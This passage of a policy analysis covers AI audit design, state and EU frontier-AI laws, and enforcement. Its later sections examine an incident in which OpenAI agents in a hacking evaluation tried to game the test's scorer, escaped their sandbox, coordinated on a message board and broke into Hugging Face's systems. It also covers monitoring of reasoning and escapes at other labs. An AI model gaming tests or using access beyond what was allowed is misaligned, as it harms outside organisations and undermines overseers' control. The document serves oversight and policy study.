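Assigning auditors at random is harder because few organisations are qualified, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lottery that excluded every auditor with a tie to the developer might have only one candidate, but including those auditors would reduce the benefit to independence. A state official could still choose the auditor from a short list. This would keep the most valuable feature of the Gujarat system, that a company can't replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

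Repeat checks would work well for anything that two teams can measure in the same way, such as how often a filter fails or whether the developer ran a test on the date it claims. They would also partly address Krell's complaint that six people can't audit a whole company. If a developer hides problems in ten of its safety decisions and outsiders examine a random fifth of all its safety decisions, they have about an 89% chance of examining at least one of the ten. This works only if the outsiders choose the sample and can recognise a problem.

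Repeat checks are much less useful for AI safety audits than for pollution audits. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney, but no instrument can show whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough, so two competent auditors may disagree without either being careless or dishonest. Paying auditors for accuracy, as judged by a second team, could even do harm, because they would earn more by predicting that team's findings than by reporting an unusual danger.

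Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close plants. The plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Under the White House accord, an honest audit goes to a committee of the developer's own board, which may or may not act on it.

Some critics argue that audits should wait for settled criteria. An auditor without criteria has to rely on personal judgment, and the public may mistake a favourable opinion for proof of safety. One reply is that criteria come partly from doing audits. American accountants had been auditing companies for decades before their profession adopted general standards in the 1940s. Checking that a company's inventory exists became normal practice after a scandal in 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented millions of dollars' worth of goods that its auditors had never inspected.

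The reply is persuasive for compliance audits, where early mistakes can probably be fixed. The first auditors in Illinois will discover which records developers fail to keep and which promises are too vague to check, and later auditors can demand better. For catastrophic risk, however, nobody should plan to learn from an AI equivalent of the McKesson & Robbins fraud. Until there are agreed criteria, a safety auditor should report what it found and what it could not assess, and should not declare that a company has passed.

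Auditors can develop shared criteria from early audits only if they can read each other's reports. Illinois will require developers to publish redacted versions of their auditors' reports, including the methods. California requires its designated organisations to send the state annual summaries of their methods, but AB 1405 does not require an auditor's account of what went wrong at a particular company to be shared outside that company.

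## Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has followed the framework it wrote. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite called this approach enforced self-regulation, in which the state requires a firm to write rules for its own conduct and punishes the firm if it breaks them.

In their version, a regulator reads each firm's draft and sends it back if it is too weak. Outside groups can also comment on the draft. The firm's own compliance staff then do most of the inspections. If managers overrule them, the head of compliance must tell the regulator.

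A law can instead set the required level of safety, as American aviation rules do. Legislators then have to know how much risk is tolerable and how to measure it, and for frontier AI they are not confident about either. Enforced self-regulation lets them use the developer's knowledge and penalize the developer for breaking its promises.

### California, New York and the EU

California adopted only part of Ayres and Braithwaite's design. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages danger from models it uses internally. No official approves the framework, but if the developer fails to follow it, the attorney general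 can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of the same size. The Paypers (2026) reports that they must register with the state and that a new office called DIGIT will oversee them. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the developers' frameworks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), DIGIT can also make rules, so New York may be able to add detail without passing another law.

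The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of what they have promised. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that supplies it. A company can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

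Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, though the Act still applies to Meta. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The safety chapter contains most of the ISO 31000 process. Signatories must search for risks beyond a fixed list, model how harm could happen, and estimate its likelihood and severity. They must decide in advance what risk they will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin, and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The chapter also divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. Each signatory still sets the most important number, its threshold for acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge it.

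| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model | Register; publish a framework; report on models | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories also give the Commission a framework and model reports |
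| Required content | Ten subjects | Similar to California's | Risk identification, analysis, acceptance criteria, safeguards, security and responsibilities |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | DIGIT and the attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
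| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The fines beside the revenue

The three regimes differ most in their fines. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. This figure is unaudited and scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue was lower. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported audited revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025.

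| Maximum fine | OpenAI, $20 billion (annualised, unaudited) | Alphabet, $400 billion (audited) |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.005% of revenue | 0.00025% of revenue |
| New York: $3 million for a later violation | 0.015% | 0.00075% |
| EU: 3% of turnover | $600 million | $12 billion |

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 26 minutes at $20 billion a year. If OpenAI skipped a promised test to launch a day earlier, a 2% increase in that day's revenue would cover the fine.

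Both states had considered larger fines. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Even $30 million would have been 0.15% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Besides leading to fines, a lawsuit could expose internal documents and embarrass executives at trial. SB 53 limits the fine per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost several million dollars. But the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is a much stronger power than either state's fines.

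### The reward for promising less

A law that punishes broken promises, like a compliance audit, gives companies a reason to promise less, and the easiest way to do that is to be vague. A developer that promises its filter will fail in fewer than 5% of attacks, measures 6%, and releases the model anyway has broken SB 53. A rival that promises "appropriate" safeguards and measures a 20% failure rate probably hasn't, although its model is less well protected.

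The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), already advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that the commitments are consistent with what they tell regulators. This advice is sensible, but a company that follows it may publish less than its engineers would be willing to promise.

A company can also keep its legally binding promises separate from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic could break the voluntary policy without necessarily violating the framework that California enforces. It still could not legally mislead the public about that policy, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

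It is unclear whether SB 53 has weakened companies' promises. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Some of these changes came after SB 53 took effect, but competition explains them at least as well, and it is the reason Anthropic gave.

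Supporters of these laws have three main replies. One is that the law can require minimum content, so a developer in California can't leave out thresholds or security. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and that approach could be very weak. The EU Code is stronger because signatories have to define measurable tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

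Developers have to explain themselves when they weaken a promise in their framework. California gives them 30 days to publish a change and their justification for it, which helps outsiders keep a record. But a developer can loosen a rule, launch a model under the new one and publish its reasons three weeks later. The reasons don't have to be good, although deliberately false ones would be illegal. Under the EU Code, signatories must keep a log of how and why they changed their frameworks, and give the Commission the updated version.

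Review by a regulator is the best safeguard against companies writing weak frameworks. Ayres and Braithwaite expected some firms to write rules that helped them evade the purpose of the law, so they wanted a regulator to approve the rules first. California has no such review. New York's review will probably help, especially if the Binghamton centre publishes criticism of weak frameworks, but it does not include the power to reject them. The Commission comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's design, because it can find that a company has not reduced its risks enough even if the company has done everything it promised.

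Without review or strong minimum content, larger fines could make the problem worse by discouraging developers from making promises. A $1 million fine does little to deter a large developer from either making a promise or breaking it, while a $1 billion fine would deter both. Legislators who want to increase the penalties should therefore also specify what the framework must promise.

### Alleged breaches up to December 2026

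California does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the wording of OpenAI's own framework required something the company had not done.

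The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a different weakness, this one in SB 53's reporting rules. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

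The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. California could perhaps have argued that the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reports that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state would still have had to prove the deception and the increase in risk. The late amendments that reduced the fine had also limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

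In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal was sensible, though OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it.

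Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did not need the amendment to act against OpenAI. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said developers had a legal duty not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, even during testing. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the lawsuit, neither brought under SB 53.

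The first uses California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This suggests that an investigator with a subpoena can learn far more than SB 53's narrow reporting rule requires companies to disclose, although these were not 80 separate cyberattacks.

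Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million. The older, general law could still cost OpenAI much more than the one written for frontier AI, because courts can count a great many violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

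The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. A judge would have to decide whether the testing was too dangerous, which is much closer to setting a safety level than to enforcing a framework.

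OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state had singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

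### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sometimes enforce a company's promise even if no AI law required the company to make it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC stated in July 2026 that a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect a consumer's choices or actions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

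Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and businesses buy access partly for that reason. If the developer then skips the tests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The agency has brought similar cases over privacy, including against GoodRx and BetterHelp, which allegedly shared customers' data after promising confidentiality. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency saying that AI companies must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". A promise in a blog post or a safety framework could therefore count as such a commitment.

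The White House accord might also be enforceable, since a signatory that falsely told customers it had hired an independent auditor could face a deception case.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook paid no fine when it settled privacy charges in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. The penalty was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, so penalties can be large, though this one came eight years after the first settlement.

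Deception law has the same weakness as SB 53. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause, or that it deceived new customers if it openly withdrew a pledge before they signed up. Deception law also protects consumers from being misled, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have read the developer's framework. The FTC could use the ban on unfair practices to address some harm even if the company broke no promise. It would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh the injury.

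The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers both unfair and deceptive practices. The agency confirmed to CBS News that on 14 October it had sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

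Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an Axios source, reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. The agency could use the marketing material to compare what the companies told customers with what their own records show. It confirmed the inquiry but did not say whether it had found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which in Engadget's view is aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation.

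### Congress and the courts

Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie writes that several bipartisan bills would require outside audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would ban the release of advanced models whose developers had not taken part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

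Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and WilmerHale expects much more AI legislation and hearings on how developers test their models. A federal law could override state AI laws. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

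The courts could weaken the state laws sooner. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that this violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws too, even if SpaceXAI loses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be vulnerable to such a ruling because they rely heavily on requiring developers to publish information. A law that limited how dangerous a released model could be would probably be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, since it would regulate what developers do more than what they say.

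## One incident judged by all three arrangements

California sued OpenAI after AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability at the time. It already had a safety framework, an incident response plan and an information security certificate, which raises the question of what each required during a test.

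### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran this one without its usual cyber filters, because refusals would make it hard to measure how well a model can hack. It relied mainly on isolation for protection. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

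Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

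METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their methods too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face detected it first. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July and told the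 public on 21 July.

OpenAI then shut down the prototype, paused some training and tightened its test environment. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

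OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI reviewed the old records with monitors it had already improved, using lessons from the incident, to spot the same kinds of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

### What the investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much text that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

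OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove almost any non-public information from their report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

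A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. Unlike the NTSB, which does not need an airline's invitation, METR needed one from OpenAI. The terms of its investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the affair, so nearly everything known about why nobody stopped the tests sooner comes from OpenAI.

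### The safety framework as it stood

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, was in force in July. Its list of risks includes the relevant one, loss of control, in much the same terms as SB 53. Its definition of severe harm also includes harm from developing a model.

The procedures are narrower than the definitions. They apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI had not deployed the prototype. The framework treats evaluations as a way to learn about danger before deployment, and does not discuss the danger an evaluation might create. These documents suggest that OpenAI had identified this type of harm but had no clear duty under the framework to control it during a test, although OpenAI could argue that "in some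 cases internally" covers tests.

The company's older Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Unless OpenAI had already rated the prototype Critical, this framework probably required little either. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which comes close to admitting this.

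OpenAI also had two response plans, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents. When agents took over an internal software service in early July, staff handled it as a security problem and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into either category. The July incident may not have been fully covered by either plan.

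The company could stop a model that it had not released to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the attack, describes how the company paused employees' access to a different model after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

### What safety engineers would have asked for

A fair assessment should use only what somebody at OpenAI knew in June, because by August it was easy to see which alarm had mattered. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's documents. The last is an inference from ordinary practice in safety-critical industries.

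| Date | What staff knew | What OpenAI did | What safety risk management would probably have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance | A near-miss report to whoever was responsible for all such tests |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | A decision by someone independent of the test, with a written reason |
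| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July | A new hazard analysis and independent approval before restarting |

A hazard analysis before the first test would have started with the protections. OpenAI had turned off its filters and was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations, so isolation was the only protection left. That isolation depended partly on a shared service that could itself reach the internet. An engineer could have asked what would happen if the service failed, even without knowing of any particular flaw in it. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but had no second barrier in case it failed.

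The same analysis might have identified the unsolved tasks as a hazard, since OpenAI's results showed which ones no model had completed. However, a test of the most capable models needs some problems that earlier models couldn't solve, and OpenAI could not easily tell these from impossible ones. It would also be unfair to expect anyone to have predicted in April that more than a thousand agents would organise themselves, although by late May the company had seen them start to do so.

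The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The case for a longer stop was much stronger on 5 July. Suppose, using invented figures, that a week's delay would have cost $1 million and a break-in at another company would have done $100 million of harm. The delay would have been worthwhile if it removed more than a 1% risk of such a break-in. Staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service, so it would have been hard to argue that the risk was below 1%.

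OpenAI closed the routes it had found without discovering why the agents tried to get out. The agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on the warning signs. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have". OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

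Formal risk management might still have failed. A risk register could have listed an escape as "unlikely", and a manager who believed the known flaw was fixed might have signed the restart form on 7 July. But somebody would have had to write down why it was safe to continue, and someone from another team who read that explanation might have remembered what happened in May.

### Standards and certificates

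OpenAI's framework lists both certification to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and audits under SOC 2, an American scheme in which accountants report on a company's controls. OpenAI says ISO/IEC 42001 informs its approach but does not claim to be certified to it.

The framework doesn't specify whether the security certificate covered the research environment. Even if it did, OpenAI says its security programme is meant to protect assets such as model weights and customer data from unauthorised access, whereas in July OpenAI's own models attacked somebody else. An auditor might have noticed weak points in the test environment, such as credentials shared by many tests, but would have had no particular reason to ask whether the company's software could harm people outside it. This is also an inference, since the audit reports are not public.

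ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, since a developer that included its test environment in the certificate's scope would have had to assess how the tests could affect society. But the developer could have left the tests out of scope, and the standard has no rule on how strongly to contain a model with a given level of hacking ability.

Biologists have such rules for pathogens. A laboratory chooses its containment according to how dangerous the organism is, even if nobody plans to sell it. A standard for AI tests could likewise specify, for each level of ability, how many independent barriers a test needs and which monitors must be running. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security firm's experts thought OpenAI's account left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

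### Similar incidents at other developers

Tests at companies other than OpenAI also went wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Google and Meta confirmed in September that some of their models had also escaped test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

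These cases make it less likely that the July attack was a freak event or the result of unusual carelessness at OpenAI, but they are not enough to rank the companies. A developer that monitors its tests closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so without a common rule on what to look for and report, a longer list of incidents may reflect closer monitoring.

The timing of disclosure also varied. OpenAI disclosed its role eight days after the break-in ended but did not describe the warning signs from May until August. Anthropic disclosed the breaches more than three months after some of its evaluations had taken place. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 probably did not cover the July attack, so the companies largely chose when and how much to disclose.

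In September OpenAI called for international standards on incident reporting, with common severity levels and thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company stressed that such standards would not automatically require licences or official approval of models. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated for their root causes, ideally by independent researchers. The two proposals could be combined, with an agreed severity level determining when a company must let outsiders investigate.

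A common rule would also help where developers share suppliers, public tests or outside testers. On 6 July OpenAI told the vendor JFrog about a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's internal service, and JFrog's other customers could have had the same weakness. ExploitGym is a public test, so its impossible tasks could push another developer's agents towards cheating too. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular, as separate from the July attack.

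This evidence does not prove that the incidents had a common cause. But if several developers share a supplier, each may see only one odd event, while a central body would see a pattern. Similarly, when an airline finds a defect in an aircraft, other airlines with the same model need to know, and a report that goes only to the first airline's regulator does not help them.

### Borrowing the safety case

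On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning that described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company conceding that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. At that point OpenAI had not committed to stopping every training run that lacked a convincing safety case.

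*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. After July, the need for an explanation at the development stage was much easier to see, because the prototype did its damage without ever reaching a customer.

Many of the guidelines respond directly to the incident. OpenAI recommends removing broken tasks from training data, penalising models that exploit their test environment, and using frontier models to attack a sandbox before relying on it. It also recommends that developers store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and set up alarms that can pause a run automatically. Each of these measures could supply evidence for a safety case. For example, a developer that claims its agents can't escape could cite repeated failed escape attempts by its strongest models.

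The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Read literally, they would have applied to the warning signs in May, when agents in training left each other messages, but not to the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during an evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August do cover evaluations. By 18 November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. It also now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

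If OpenAI had needed a safety case to resume its tests on 7 July, the main claim would have been that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. The evidence would have been that staff had rebuilt the service and closed the known routes out. A sceptical reader would have asked why the agents had been trying to get out and what would stop them from finding another way. The leaders in charge would have had no good answer, because they did not understand what the agents had been doing.

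The case should therefore have failed if its reader was free to reject it. But OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so even internal review appears to be optional.
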